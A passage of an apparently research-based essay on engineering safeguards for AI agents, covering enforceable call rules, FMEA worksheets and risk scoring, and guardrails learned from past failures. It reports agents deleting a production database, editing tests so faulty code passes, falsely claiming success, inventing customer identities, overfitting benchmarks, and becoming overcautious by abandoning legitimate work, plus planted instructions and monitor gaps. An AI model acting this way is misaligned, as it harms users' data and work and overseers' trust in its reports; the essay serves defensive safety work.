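Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves a more general limit on rules of this kind. A gate that inspects each call before it runs, and cannot undo earlier calls, cannot guarantee that a confirmation eventually follows every payment. It cannot reverse a payment that goes unconfirmed, and refusing the payment would also block an agent that would have confirmed it. The calendar rule has much the same problem. After an update, the gate can refuse every other call until the emails have gone out, but if the agent simply ends its run, the attendees are not notified. A team that needs a guarantee could have the harness send a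 standard notice itself.

To decide what happens at each call, Doshi and colleagues sort the rules into four tiers:

- **Blocklist:** refuse the call, as when private data would flow into `send_email`.
- **Mustlist:** require a call, such as one email per attendee after each update.
- **Allowlist:** let a call through without asking the user. The agent need not ask, for instance, whether the first notification after an update is necessary.
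- **Confirmation:** ask the user when a case is ambiguous or the stakes are high, such as when an email might need to include private information.

The tiers are meant to limit user prompts to decisions that could lead to a real loss. That should help with the fatigue that Anthropic measured in testers who had answered many permission prompts, though Doshi and colleagues did not test this.

### The check in Alloy

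Doshi and colleagues tested their design in Alloy, a language for describing a system in logic. Alloy's analyser searches for sequences of events that violate a stated property. Their model represents the steps of a run, the tools and the messages that pass between them, with labels for confidentiality and integrity. A condition called `private_leak` is true whenever private data reaches an unauthorised tool. The model represents user confirmation as a step that must come before certain calls.

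The analyser examines every possible run up to a fixed size. Without the rules, it quickly found runs in which private data ended up in an external email. With the rules, it found none. It also found that the rules still allowed useful runs, in which the agent creates an event, reschedules it and emails the participants without a leak. This matters because rules that blocked everything would also have prevented every leak.

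The guarantee covers only the modelled tools, and only for runs up to the size that the analyser searched. A team that gives the agent a fourth tool, such as a chat app, has to extend the model and run the check again. The check involved no language model and no working calendar. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program that would intercept real calls, and listed it as their next step.

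The guarantee also depends on correct labels. If the calendar labels the medical appointment as public, an email that describes it breaks no rule. Doshi and colleagues propose that every MCP server be required to label what its tools can do, how confidential their data is and whether their output is trustworthy. They expect that companies can trust the labels on their own tools, but think tools from an open market would need certification or some other check.

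MCP itself offers much less. Its existing labels are optional hints, and a server can mark a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files (Model Context Protocol, 2026). GitHub and OpenAI's joint proposal for trust and sensitivity labels was still a draft in March 2026. The protocol's maintainers rely on sandboxes and network controls for guarantees.

Some labels are hard to get right. A program can look up who is attending an event in the calendar, but deciding whether a passage contains personal information takes judgement. Because only a fallible judge can supply that label, as Ray notes, a rule that uses it is no more reliable than the judge.

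### Enforcement on running agents

Other researchers have since built programs that check the calls of running agents. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes one that guards an agent with access to classified files and an email tool. Under one of its policies, the agent may read any file, but the program blocks outgoing email once both sensitive data and untrusted text have entered the agent's context. No planted instruction led to data theft in five trials of each policy, which is encouraging, but the test was very small. The system in *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks the order of an agent's calls, their arguments and the movement of data between them. Its rules come from the agent's operators and the written specifications of the agent's skills, so it could enforce the results of a hazard analysis but doesn't supply one.

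The best measurements come from Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, a follow-up that shares three authors with the calendar paper. They judged that ordinary program code could enforce 93 (74%) of 126 safety and security requirements for an airline agent, an in-car assistant and a medical-records agent. Only five of the 93 needed ordering or data-flow rules, and most of the others needed a simple check, such as whether a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. By this measure, the calendar agent is an unusually hard case, and many teams could get most of the benefit from much simpler rules.

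Doshi and colleagues also ran the agents with the requirements written only in the prompt. The agents broke at least one enforceable requirement in 20% to 78% of runs, with the highest rate on medical tasks designed to provoke violations. Moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 cut the rate on airline tasks from 52% to 20%, so current models probably do better still. With the guardrails on, violations necessarily fell to zero, because the same checks both blocked and counted them. Doshi and colleagues had been prepared to give up some usefulness for guarantees, but none of the agents completed fewer tasks with the guardrails on. The in-car assistant's completion rate rose from 59% to 72%, perhaps because a refusal came with an explanation and the agent could try again.

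Some of the medical agent's requirements came from STPA. An automated version of the method produced 5,138 candidates, from which the researchers drew a small sample, and GPT-5.2 wrote further requirements directly. Code could enforce 34 of the medical agent's final 57 requirements, compared with 59 of 69 for the other two agents. Hazard analysis may therefore uncover more problems that fixed rules can't handle, but the published totals don't separate the STPA requirements from the rest. Across the three agents, the requirements that code couldn't enforce included rules about tone, bans on invented information and anything that called for common sense. Doshi and colleagues avoided the same difficulty with "only essential details" by replacing it with a rule about who is attending.

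### Agents with a narrow job

*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) objects that rules derived from STPA require somebody to list the hazards at design time, and proposes evaluating policies against the live state of the system instead. Live state is useful because it would show, for instance, whether an update had gone through before the agent announced it. But somebody still has to write the policies and know what they should prevent.

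The objection is stronger for general-purpose agents, as Doshi and colleagues largely concede. They restrict their approach to task-specific agents because a general-purpose agent's scope is too wide for anyone to state its safety requirements precisely. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern when they reviewed 80 safety and security benchmarks for agents. Five of the 25 benchmarks for specialised agents included verifiable rules for the agent as a whole, but none of the 55 for general-purpose agents did.

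Hong and colleagues classify command-line coding agents such as Claude Code as general-purpose. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was doing similar work with similarly broad tools, so these rules probably can't cover it either. An agent with a shell and a network connection can reach a database by more routes than a team could label. An analyst can still apply STPA's four steps to such an agent, but the result is more likely to be a limit on its credentials than a rule about the order of its calls.

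## Listing how each component can fail: FMEA

An agent with a shell can issue more commands than any team could list, but it has only a handful of parts. Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) starts from those parts. Analysts ask how each one could fail and trace the consequences for the whole system. *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) dates the method to a 1949 US military standard. Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s, and hospitals now use it too.

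### Filling in the worksheet

*An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) sets out the usual procedure. The team breaks the system down by function and lists each component's failure modes, the ways it could fail to perform its function. It records the possible causes of each failure mode and the effects, both locally and higher up in the system. Then it scores the failure modes and proposes remedies. The worksheet also has columns for existing safeguards, both those that prevent the cause and those that detect the cause or the failure once it has occurred.

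Here are five rows for a coding agent that has to make a failing test suite pass. Several entries adapt failure modes from *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026).

| Component | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Detection | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Requests a command that drops a production table | Mistakes the production database for a test copy | Customers' records are gone | A classifier reads the command before it runs | A rule denies the most common table-dropping commands |
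| Retrieval | Returns an out-of-date setup guide | Nobody removed the old version | The agent installs the wrong library | The tests fail | Owners review the guides once a year |
| Memory | Loses the instruction "never touch production" | A summary replaced the early messages | The agent carries on as if the instruction had never existed | None | None |
| Tool interface | Returns times in the wrong time zone | An update changed the tool's output format | Reports show the wrong times | A developer may notice | None |
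| Human approval | The developer approves a dangerous command unread | Dozens of harmless prompts came first | The command runs | None | Training |

The rows are connected. Losing the instruction is a failure mode in the memory's row, but it could also be a cause in the model's row. Barsalou notes that the same event can be a cause, a failure mode or an effect, depending on which part of the chain the analyst is examining.

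He also points out that extra controls rarely make a failure less severe, because they don't change what happens if the failure gets past them. Reducing severity usually takes a different design. In the model's row, a better classifier would improve detection, and clearer database names might make the mistake rarer. A read-only account would reduce the severity, because the command would fail. The worksheet therefore helps to separate structural fixes, such as Replit's separate databases, from rules against a single command.

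### The risk priority number

A worksheet can run to hundreds of rows, so the team has to decide where to start. Traditionally it gives each failure mode three scores from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the effect would be, occurrence is how often the cause is likely to arise, and detection is how hard the problem is to catch, so a 10 means that nobody would catch it. The team multiplies the scores to get the risk priority number (RPN) and works down from the highest:

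RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

*An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) describes the third score as the likelihood of detection in later tests. That suits a car part, which is inspected before anyone drives the car, but an agent's command may not go through any later test. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a team should score its chance of catching a command before it runs. An alert that arrives afterwards helps only if somebody can still undo or limit the damage.

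Suppose the team scores the deletion of production data 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and, because it trusts the classifier, 4 for detection. The RPN is 80. The time-zone error does little harm but happens often, and developers catch it about half the time, so the team scores it 3, 8 and 5, for an RPN of 120. The team therefore fixes the time-zone error before it addresses the deletion of customers' records.

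The problem comes from multiplying the scores. Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, explains that they are ordinal, meaning they put failures in order but don't measure the distance between them. A severity of 10 is worse than a 5, but not necessarily twice as bad. If the team relabelled its top severity score as 16 instead of 10, every failure would keep its place on the severity scale, but the deletion's RPN would rise to 128 and overtake the time-zone error. Because the RPN ranking depends on arbitrary labels, it is a poor guide to what to fix first.

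The gaps between scores can also be very uneven. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes a scale on which an occurrence score of 5 means once every six months and a 9 means once every three or four days. A failure scored 9 happens about 50 times as often as one scored 5, but its score is less than twice as high. Multiplication would make sense with real quantities, as when Pan and colleagues estimate risk as the probability of a violation times its expected severity.

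The three scores can combine in 1,000 ways but produce only 120 different RPNs. The time-zone error's RPN of 120 can arise in 24 ways, so a threat to life with a severity of 10, an occurrence of 6 and a detection score of 2 would get the same RPN. Small disagreements about a score can also change the RPN a great deal. Shebl and colleagues show that adding one point of severity to scores of 3, 8 and 8 raises the RPN by 64, while adding one to scores of 8, 3 and 8 raises it by only 24.

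The same problem arose in a British cancer centre's FMEA of its lung radiotherapy service, reported by Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021) in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*. Coaching patients' breathing when they didn't need it received the highest RPN, 400. Treating the wrong patient scored 40 and missed the top ten, because staff thought it was rare and easy to catch.

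Gilmore and Rowbottom also tried writing the three scores side by side, with severity first, instead of multiplying them. Wheeler recommends a similar code. They subtracted one from each score to keep it to a single digit, so the production deletion would become 913 and the time-zone error 274. In Gilmore and Rowbottom's ranking, treating the wrong patient moved up to joint third. The code preserves the order of the scores, but it also puts any failure with a slightly higher severity first, however rare it is. A team would still need judgement to choose between 811 and 799.

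### Action Priority

In 2019 the American and German car industries published a joint handbook that replaced the RPN with a lookup table called Action Priority. The table weights severity most, then occurrence, then detection. If the rating is High, the team must act or write down why its current controls are enough. If it is Medium, the team should do the same, and if it is Low, the team decides what to do.

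The table does correct some rankings. In an example from HBK's *Examining Risk Priority Numbers in FMEA*, a failure scored 10, 4 and 2 has an RPN of 80, and one scored 7, 4 and 4 has an RPN of 112. Action Priority reverses the order, rating the first High and the second Medium.

But it still rates the deletion of the production database below the time-zone error. In the matrix that Barsalou reproduces, the deletion's scores of 10, 2 and 4 give a Low rating, while the time-zone error's 3, 8 and 5 give a Medium. The deletion would rate Medium if its detection score were 5, and High if it were 7. Any failure with an occurrence score of 1 rates Low, even if it would be catastrophic and impossible to detect.

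This is more reasonable than it looks, because Action Priority ranks the need for further action, not the size of the risk. A Low rating for the deletion means the present controls are good enough, if the scores of 2 and 4 are right. That is a big assumption for an agent, because Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of the dangerous actions in its test set and could miss the same kind of command repeatedly.

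Barsalou also tested whether the new table would save work. He generated 10,000 random sets of scores and compared the table's ratings with a common cut-off, an RPN of 100. The number of sets rated High or Medium was about the same as the number with an RPN of at least 100, so a team that acted on all High and Medium ratings would do about as much work as before, but on different failures. Of the 3,199 sets rated High, 249 had an RPN below 100. Real scores are not random, so the proportions will vary between companies.

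### Three adaptations for agents

Pan and colleagues published the fullest adaptation, AI-FMEA, in September 2026. They sort failures into four levels: technical components, the agent's operating loop, the agent's conduct, and the network of agents and people around it. Their table lists 12 failure modes with typical causes, warning signs and controls. The row on unsafe actions covers much of what happened to PocketOS. The causes include excess permissions, a mistaken target and no way to reverse the action. The warning signs include access to credentials and attempted destructive calls, and the controls include confirmation and an independent check on each action.

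Pan and colleagues did not test the table on an agent, and they give no scores for severity, occurrence or detection. Their three case studies cover self-driving cars, an image classifier and a simulation of how perception errors spread. The studies show that older statistical methods for reliability can work on AI systems, but not that an AI-FMEA would find an agent's hazards. For now the table is a well-organised checklist that a team could use to fill in its first worksheet.

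In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment and used FMEA to sort problems that monitors had already found. Their agent audited the accounts of fictional companies. It had two known defects: it read every document as an invoice, and its cross-checking stage received no other documents to compare. The researchers planted one error in each of 100 sets of documents and ran the agent 220 times, on sets with and without errors.

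The monitors produced 10,453 findings. Using severity levels adapted from MIL-STD-882E, the system sent the 243 rated critical to human reviewers and the other 10,210 to automated tracking. This left people far less to review, but 220 of the 243 came from a quirk of the test, in which hidden Macintosh files inflated the number of documents the monitor expected, leaving only 23 others. Of the findings sent to automated tracking, 10,057 came from the invoice defect, which had helped make the agent unable to find the planted errors. They were sent there because the monitor that caught the defect had been assigned a severity of "marginal" in advance. An ordinary FMEA worksheet would have recorded the defect once, in the row for the component that extracts data, where an engineer could have judged how much it mattered.

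The monitors could not distinguish runs with planted errors from clean ones, because the defects produced the same findings in both. Boston and colleagues also proposed rating probability and exposure, meaning how widely a failure's effects spread, but the experiment used severity alone. The experiment shows that fixed rules can shorten a queue of alerts, but it is still unknown whether the 23 remaining findings were the right ones for people to read.

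In their July 2025 guidance on multi-agent systems, Reid and colleagues describe six failure modes in how agents interact. Suppose a company's HR agent tells an IT agent to set up an account for a new employee and a finance agent to arrange the pay. A wrong start date could spread to all three, or a detail could be lost in a message between two of them. Agents built on similar models could fail on the same input, or accept each other's mistakes instead of checking them. The other two failure modes are false assumptions about what another agent knows or will do, and goals that make sense for each agent but lead to bad results for the company.

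Reid and colleagues suggest measuring these failures first in simulations, then in stages that expose the company to gradually greater harm. They tested none of this themselves. They also leave each organisation to judge severity and choose remedies, so their guidance fills only the first few columns of an FMEA worksheet.

### Sound parts and missing checks

FMEA examines one component at a time, so it can miss harm that comes from a combination of components. Barsalou lists its inability to handle failures that require several events at once among its weaknesses. This gap could be large for agents. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) cites research that traced most failures of multi-agent systems to specification and coordination rather than to the limits of the underlying model.

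Pan and colleagues give an example in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an old procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. They observe that no component appears to have failed on its own. But if the team defined retrieval's function as returning the current procedure, rather than just a relevant one, then retrieval did fail, and the worksheet has a row for it. A careful analyst can catch some interactions this way. The calendar agent that told Bob about a medical appointment is harder to catch, because the tools that read the calendar and sent the email did what they were designed to do.

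FMEA's defenders can reply that it takes little time and that engineers in many industries already know it. The cancer centre's seven-person team agreed on 36 failure modes in about 30 hours of combined staff time, but about a third of the 38 incidents staff had reported over two years matched none of them. More thorough analyses take longer, and Gilmore and Rowbottom cite one that took 258 hours to assess 409 failure modes. Language models can speed up the drafting, but *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) warns that their scoring is inconsistent and that people need to check the results. Familiarity is also less of an advantage in AI. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, 2025) lists a close relative of FMEA among the methods that are uncommon or entirely new in the field.

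A better argument for FMEA is that it makes missing checks visible. Every row has a cell for detection, so the team has to write "None" where no check exists. At the cancer centre, staff could override a failed check of the radiation dose. The centre had training and clear flow charts to prevent this, but no way to detect it when it happened. The team gave this failure a detection score of 10, and it came second in the RPN ranking. Multiplying by the detection score can raise the rank of a trivial failure, but here it drew attention to a serious one.

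The coding agent's worksheet has the same kind of gap in the row for human approval. A team may think of the developer as the safeguard for every other component and never ask what happens when the developer makes a mistake. STPA could also expose this gap, but FMEA exposes it simply by treating the developer as another component that can fail.

### Where occurrence scores come from

A team can often judge severity by thinking through the consequences, but occurrence is about how often a failure happens, and guesses about that vary widely. When members of the cancer centre's team first scored 34 failure modes separately, they differed by more than five points on at least one of the three scores for half of the failure modes. They settled the differences in a meeting, but the scores they agreed on were not necessarily accurate.

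Shebl and colleagues compared such scores with incident reports. Two teams at English hospitals had analysed the use of two intravenous antibiotics, and they expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month. Staff who had reported similar incidents mostly expected a repeat about once a year. The teams' scores for each failure had little relation to how often staff had reported it. The teams may have been too pessimistic, but staff don't report every failure, so the reports are not a reliable measure either.

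For agents, the figures are scarcer still. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) works through an example of an AI system whose training rewards it for deceiving human reviewers. It gives the occurrence only as "low but non-zero", which covers a wide range of rates. A count of incidents isn't enough without a measure of use. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions on which self-driving test cars from four companies left autonomous mode, and found that accounting for mileage changed how the companies ranked. Published stories about agents rarely include the number of tasks or tool calls that went well, so Pan and colleagues use them to identify causes but don't calculate rates.

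A company can do better with its own agents, because the harness can log every call. But the team may have to restart the count after changing the model, the prompt or a tool, since Pan and colleagues warn that evidence from the old configuration may no longer hold.

These scores can determine what gets fixed. A team that has never lost a production database might give that failure an occurrence score of 2. After reading about the two volumes that Railway's customers lost in April 2026, it might choose 4. The RPN would double to 160, exceeding that of the time-zone error, and the Action Priority would rise from Low to High. The two losses don't establish a rate, so the 4 would still be a judgement, but a better-informed one than the 2.

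A team can also update its worksheet whenever someone reports an incident. In a radiotherapy pilot described in *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, two safety officers investigated each report and worked to prevent a repeat. A third officer, trained in FMEA, checked whether the problem was already in the database of failure modes and, if not, whether it belonged in the risk assessment.

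## How far a guardrail reaches beyond the failure that prompted it

A team that adds a guardrail after every failure gets general protection only if each guardrail also stops failures that differ from the one that prompted it. PocketOS, for example, had a rule against destructive git commands, but its agent deleted the database with a web request. Several research groups have built systems that write rules from failures automatically, and their experiments give some idea of how far such rules reach.

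### The AIR framework

Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, describe the fullest of these systems, the Agent Incident Response (AIR) framework. In one of their examples, a user asks a coding agent to tidy a project folder and report on the computer's configuration. The agent copies a system file that lists user accounts into an unprotected folder. The framework then works in four steps:

1. The tool call triggers a check. Each incident rule names one tool, here the one that runs Python code, and the framework skips rules for tools the agent has not just used.
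2. The agent compares the resulting state with a plain-English description of an incident, in this case that a sensitive file has ended up in an unprotected directory.
3. If the description fits, the agent follows the rule's instructions for containment and recovery. It deletes the copy, confirms that no other sensitive files are exposed, and abandons the original task.
4. The agent writes a new rule based on its plan, the tool call and the outcome. From then on, the framework compares each new plan with that rule and blocks the next action if they match.

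The first check runs only after the action, so the framework lets an incident happen once and then tries to prevent a repeat. Recovery is often impossible, since nobody can undo the publication of a private file, for example. Xiao and colleagues therefore did not score recovery for 18 of their 25 categories of coding incident.

In the example, the new rule blocks any plan that "suggests copying files from system directories into user-level folders". It would still let the agent copy a password file from one project folder to another, but would block a harmless copy of the system's time-zone settings. The agent can also still read the system files. Although the framework enforces the block, the agent's own model judges whether a plan matches the rule. A model that mistakes a production database for a test copy while planning could make the same mistake while checking the plan.

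Xiao and colleagues tested the framework on three kinds of agent, all running GPT-5. They used 750 risky coding tasks from the RedCode benchmark, 250 household tasks for a simulated robot from SafeAgentBench, and 210 browser tasks from RiOSWorld, which include phishing emails and fraudulent websites. Many tasks produced no incident, because the agent refused or wasn't capable enough to cause one. The totals below cover the remaining tasks.

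| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Same incident later prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 567 | 542 | 535 |
| Household robot | 143 | 143 | 138 |
| Browser | 47 | 44 | 43 |

One coding category lists more preventions than detections, so the coding totals may be slightly off, but the rates are high for all three agents.

The framework raised no false alarms on 50 safe household tasks and 35 safe browser tasks. The household tasks were a fair challenge because each resembled a dangerous one. For example, the robot put a potato in the microwave instead of a fork. But zero false alarms in 50 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. The browser result is weaker because the agent completed only eight of the 35 tasks. Both counts also cover only tasks that the framework wrongly treated as incidents. Xiao and colleagues don't report separately how many safe plans the new rules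 blocked, the error that would most worry a team as its rules multiplied.

### Known hazards and repeated tasks

These results depend on incident rules that the researchers wrote by hand from each benchmark's risk categories. They knew that the household tasks would include fires, electric shocks and spills, and wrote two to five rules for each category. In effect, they had already done a simple hazard analysis. If an incident matches none of these rules, the framework does not detect it and writes no new rule in response.

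This is a bigger problem for harm that is hard to recognise, such as the calendar agent's email about a medical appointment, than for obvious losses. Any team can describe a deleted customer database without knowing how an agent might delete it, and the framework could then add the routes one at a time.

Xiao and colleagues also asked GPT-5 to write the incident rules, giving it a description of the agent and its tools, three rules written by people, and examples of risky tasks. Detection fell to 85% for the coding agent, 96% for the robot and 89% for the browser agent, and the resulting guardrails prevented about 90% of repeats. Some rules were too specific, such as one about metal forks in microwaves that would miss other metal objects. Others were too vague, such as a warning that a microwave may cause a fire. A few called for impossible repairs, such as restoring a deleted file. These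 rules also depended on prior knowledge, since GPT-5 was given sample tasks and wrote the rules for the benchmark's categories.

The other limitation is that a new rule counted as successful if it prevented "the same incident in future runs". Preventing a repeat is useful, but it doesn't show that the rule would stop a different agent, command or route from causing the same loss.

In a further experiment that comes closer to testing this, Xiao and colleagues ran a sample of tasks three times, adding or refining rules after each round. Incidents on 100 coding tasks fell from 54 to 6 and then to none, and those on 100 household tasks fell from 67 to 5 and then to 2. The coding agent ended up with only nine rules, so each must have covered several similar tasks. However, every round used the same tasks, so the experiment didn't test the rules on new ones. The incident counts also don't measure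 how much legitimate work the rules blocked.

### Tasks the rules had not seen

In *AgentGuard*, Dai and Wang (2026) condensed 461 recorded failures by coding agents on 282 tasks into 15 rules and set aside 100 other tasks for testing. In one failure, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug changed the test so that the faulty code would pass. The resulting rule forbids this unless the user asked for a change to the test, and it specifies what the agent should do instead.

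On the new tasks, the share of runs with some kind of misbehaviour, such as editing files outside the task or falsely claiming success, fell from 69% to 27%. Fully successful runs rose from 22% to 35%. Lessons from one set of failures clearly helped with others, although the agent still misbehaved at least once on 36 of the 100 tasks. The rules also made the agent too cautious, and it refused or abandoned legitimate work in 19% of runs, compared with none before.

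Dai and Wang's rules are prompt instructions, not guardrails, so the agent could ignore them. The reviewers could also tell which runs had used the rules. A more basic concern is that the old and new tasks came from the same source and had the same design, in which ordinary work contained one trap, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. An agent that learned to look for the trap would do well on both sets.

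Automatic changes to an agent's harness also come from studying failures, although they are meant to improve performance, not safety. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) estimates that on average 89% of the improvement from these changes came from overfitting to the particular test. Some revised harnesses contained ready-made solutions to the benchmark's problems. Testing on unseen questions did not always reveal the overfitting, because those questions could share the same quirks. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that revised harnesses transferred poorly to new command-line tasks. When the agents had no test results to learn from, revision cut GPT-5.4's success rate from 75% to 70%.

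*RIMRULE* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Its rules, also drawn from failures, helped a language model use tools more accurately on unseen cases. Merging similar rules reduced their number by 7% on one benchmark and 20% on another, and improved accuracy further. Rules can therefore carry over to related tasks, especially when similar ones are merged, but none of these experiments tested whether they carry over to a new kind of hazard.

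### LiSA and the evidence behind a rule

A rule drawn from one complaint may be wrong or much too broad. LiSA, which Kim and colleagues built to learn from users' reports, limits the influence of such rules. It leaves the underlying guardrail model unchanged and gives the model extra guidance when deciding whether to allow or refuse a request.

At the end of each day, a larger model reads the reported mistakes and writes up to three broad policies, such as one allowing people in confidential jobs to share public information. LiSA also groups similar past cases. Where a group contains both allowed and refused cases, LiSA adds local rules that describe the difference. For example, it may be fine to mention that a friend attended a public lecture, but not if it was a fringe event. LiSA merges similar policies and rebuilds the local rules at every update, which keeps the collection from growing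 with every report.

Before using a broad policy, LiSA estimates how reliable it is. It starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then counts the reports that support the policy (*s*) and those that contradict it (*c*). The updated estimate is a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion:

accuracy ~ Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*)

LiSA uses the estimate's 5% lower bound, the value that the true accuracy has a 95% chance of exceeding. If no report contradicts the policy, the bound has a simple formula:

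lower bound = 0.05^(1/(*s* + 1))

With one supporting report, the bound is 0.05^(1/2), or about 0.22. With twenty, it is 0.05^(1/21), or about 0.87. Both policies have been right every time so far, but the second has much more evidence. LiSA uses a policy only if the bound is at least 0.55. Four supporting reports fall just short, and five give 0.61. A single contradiction raises the requirement to about seven supporting reports. Local rules don't have to pass this test, because Kim and colleagues want the model to see evidence of a conflict even when there is little of it.

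The calculation is sound, but LiSA initially credits a new policy with every report from that day that has the same correct answer, whatever the report was about. A policy that allows talk of public lectures could gain support from a wrongly refused request about office supplies. A policy with twenty supporting reports may therefore have had far fewer than twenty real tests.

In simulations by Kim and colleagues, LiSA still raised the average F1 score across three benchmarks from 0.818 to 0.962. The F1 score ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed violations and needless refusals. Two of the benchmarks, PrivacyLens+ and ConFaide+, cover whether it is appropriate to share information, and the third, AgentHarm, covers harmful requests to agents. The guardrail handled 50 or 60 requests a day for five or ten days, and the researchers measured its performance on separate scenarios.

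The researchers then reversed 20% of the reported labels at random. LiSA still scored 0.917, but only 0.854 without the evidence test. When all the labels were correct, removing that test made almost no difference, so waiting for more reports helped mainly when some of them were wrong. Removing the local rules lowered the score with correct labels from 0.962 to 0.931.

This is some of the best evidence that learning from failures can protect against more than exact repeats. But LiSA received a report of every mistake in the simulation, whereas real users miss many mistakes and may all misunderstand the same rule in the same way. Waiting for five reports is reasonable for an awkward message but not for a deleted database. For losses that serious, a team should act on the first report and accept that the rule may be too broad.

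### When rules pile up

*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) recorded failures in a working system as its rules accumulated. For six weeks, AI agents edited files that held the researcher's job applications, language study and deadlines. Every mistake that seemed likely to recur had to lead to a written instruction or an automatic check. The final record contained 118 failures. The same kind of failure happened again after 39 of them, while after eight it did not happen again for at least a week. The outcome of the other 71 was unknown. These figures do not measure how often guardrails fail, because in 57 cases the only fix was to correct the affected file.

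The largest group of failures involved outdated documentation. The researcher added a check for files that had to change together, but then the agents left outdated counts in other files. The researcher added a check for counts, and then the agents left outdated references to renamed scripts. Each check stopped the pattern it described, but a different form of the problem appeared within nine days.

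One check on shell commands was both too narrow and too broad. It blocked a git command that discards unsaved work, but missed the same command when an extra option came before the word "reset". It also blocked a harmless edit because the accompanying message quoted a forbidden command. The check was still useful. In the sessions with surviving logs, it stopped all four attempts to overwrite the history of a shared repository and 13 of 19 commands to delete whole folders.

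The written rules grew from 4,921 words to 17,366 in 18 days. The researcher cut them by about a third, but they then grew another 27%. The system had one user, and its rules covered matters as minor as punctuation, so a company's list might grow more slowly. But Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites similar findings from larger studies. Chakrabarti found that instruction files in 1,867 software projects more than tripled on average in length, and that developers were less likely to delete older instructions. Some of those instructions may become unnecessary when the model changes.

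More rules also create more chances for conflict. *VEPA* (2026) describes how two rules learned from separate failures can require opposite decisions about the same action. Suppose one complaint leads to a rule that lets an agent delete old test databases, and another to a rule that bans all deletions during a code freeze. Both rules are sensible, but the team has to decide which one takes priority during a freeze. A new rule can also reverse decisions that the existing rules got right, so a team should replay past successes as well as the failure it is fixing. Teams cannot yet depend on language models to settle conflicts between rules. *SafePyramid* (2026) tested ten leading models and five specialised guardrail models on written policies, and found them far from reliable when one rule depended on another.

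Checks also take time. The AIR framework made safe household tasks 44% slower and safe browser tasks 40% slower. Xiao and colleagues don't report the slowdown for the coding agent, which did nearly all its work through one tool. Since the tool determines which checks run, almost every rule would apply at almost every step, and the delay could grow with the number of rules. Xiao and colleagues suggest screening the code for risky patterns first or running a smaller model in parallel.

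A team can avoid blocking too much by asking a person to approve doubtful actions, but every such rule adds to the prompts that person has to read. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge the command's effect. A request to run a setup script, for instance, doesn't show what the script will do. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time.

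The same thing seems to happen in code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agent-written code. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Some of this change could be justified trust, but approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. Experienced users may also supervise differently. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that they auto-approve Claude Code's actions more often but also interrupt it more often.

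### Blocked actions and safely completed tasks

Even a guardrail that catches most dangerous actions may not lead to safe work. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which a guardrail stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet agents completed tasks safely and correctly less than 5% of the time in most settings. The reviewers attribute this to agents finding other unsafe routes after a block.

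The result comes from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested two small open models as customer-service agents for an airline and a shop on the τ-bench benchmark. In the strictest setup, a verifier compared each proposed action with the company's policies. The verifier was the same model as the agent, with different instructions. If it rejected an action, the agent could try again, up to three times. The table compares this setup with an agent that had no verifier.

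| Model and setting | Completed, no verifier | Completed, with verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed safely, with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Safe completion was already below 3% without a verifier, so blocking did not cause the low rates. The verifier raised safe completion slightly in three of the four settings, and overall completion barely changed. The agents were poor at these tasks and usually broke a rule when they succeeded. The 94% figure is the best case, from GPT-OSS-20B in the shop. Nearly all of that model's successful runs there still contained a violation, so the verifier must have missed much of what the researchers' audit caught.

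The explanation about other unsafe routes is also weaker than the review suggests. The most common violation was inventing details such as a customer's identity. In Sah and colleagues' example, a customer hesitated to share personal information, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the system accepted it. That run had no verifier, so no block had pushed the agent to invent the details.

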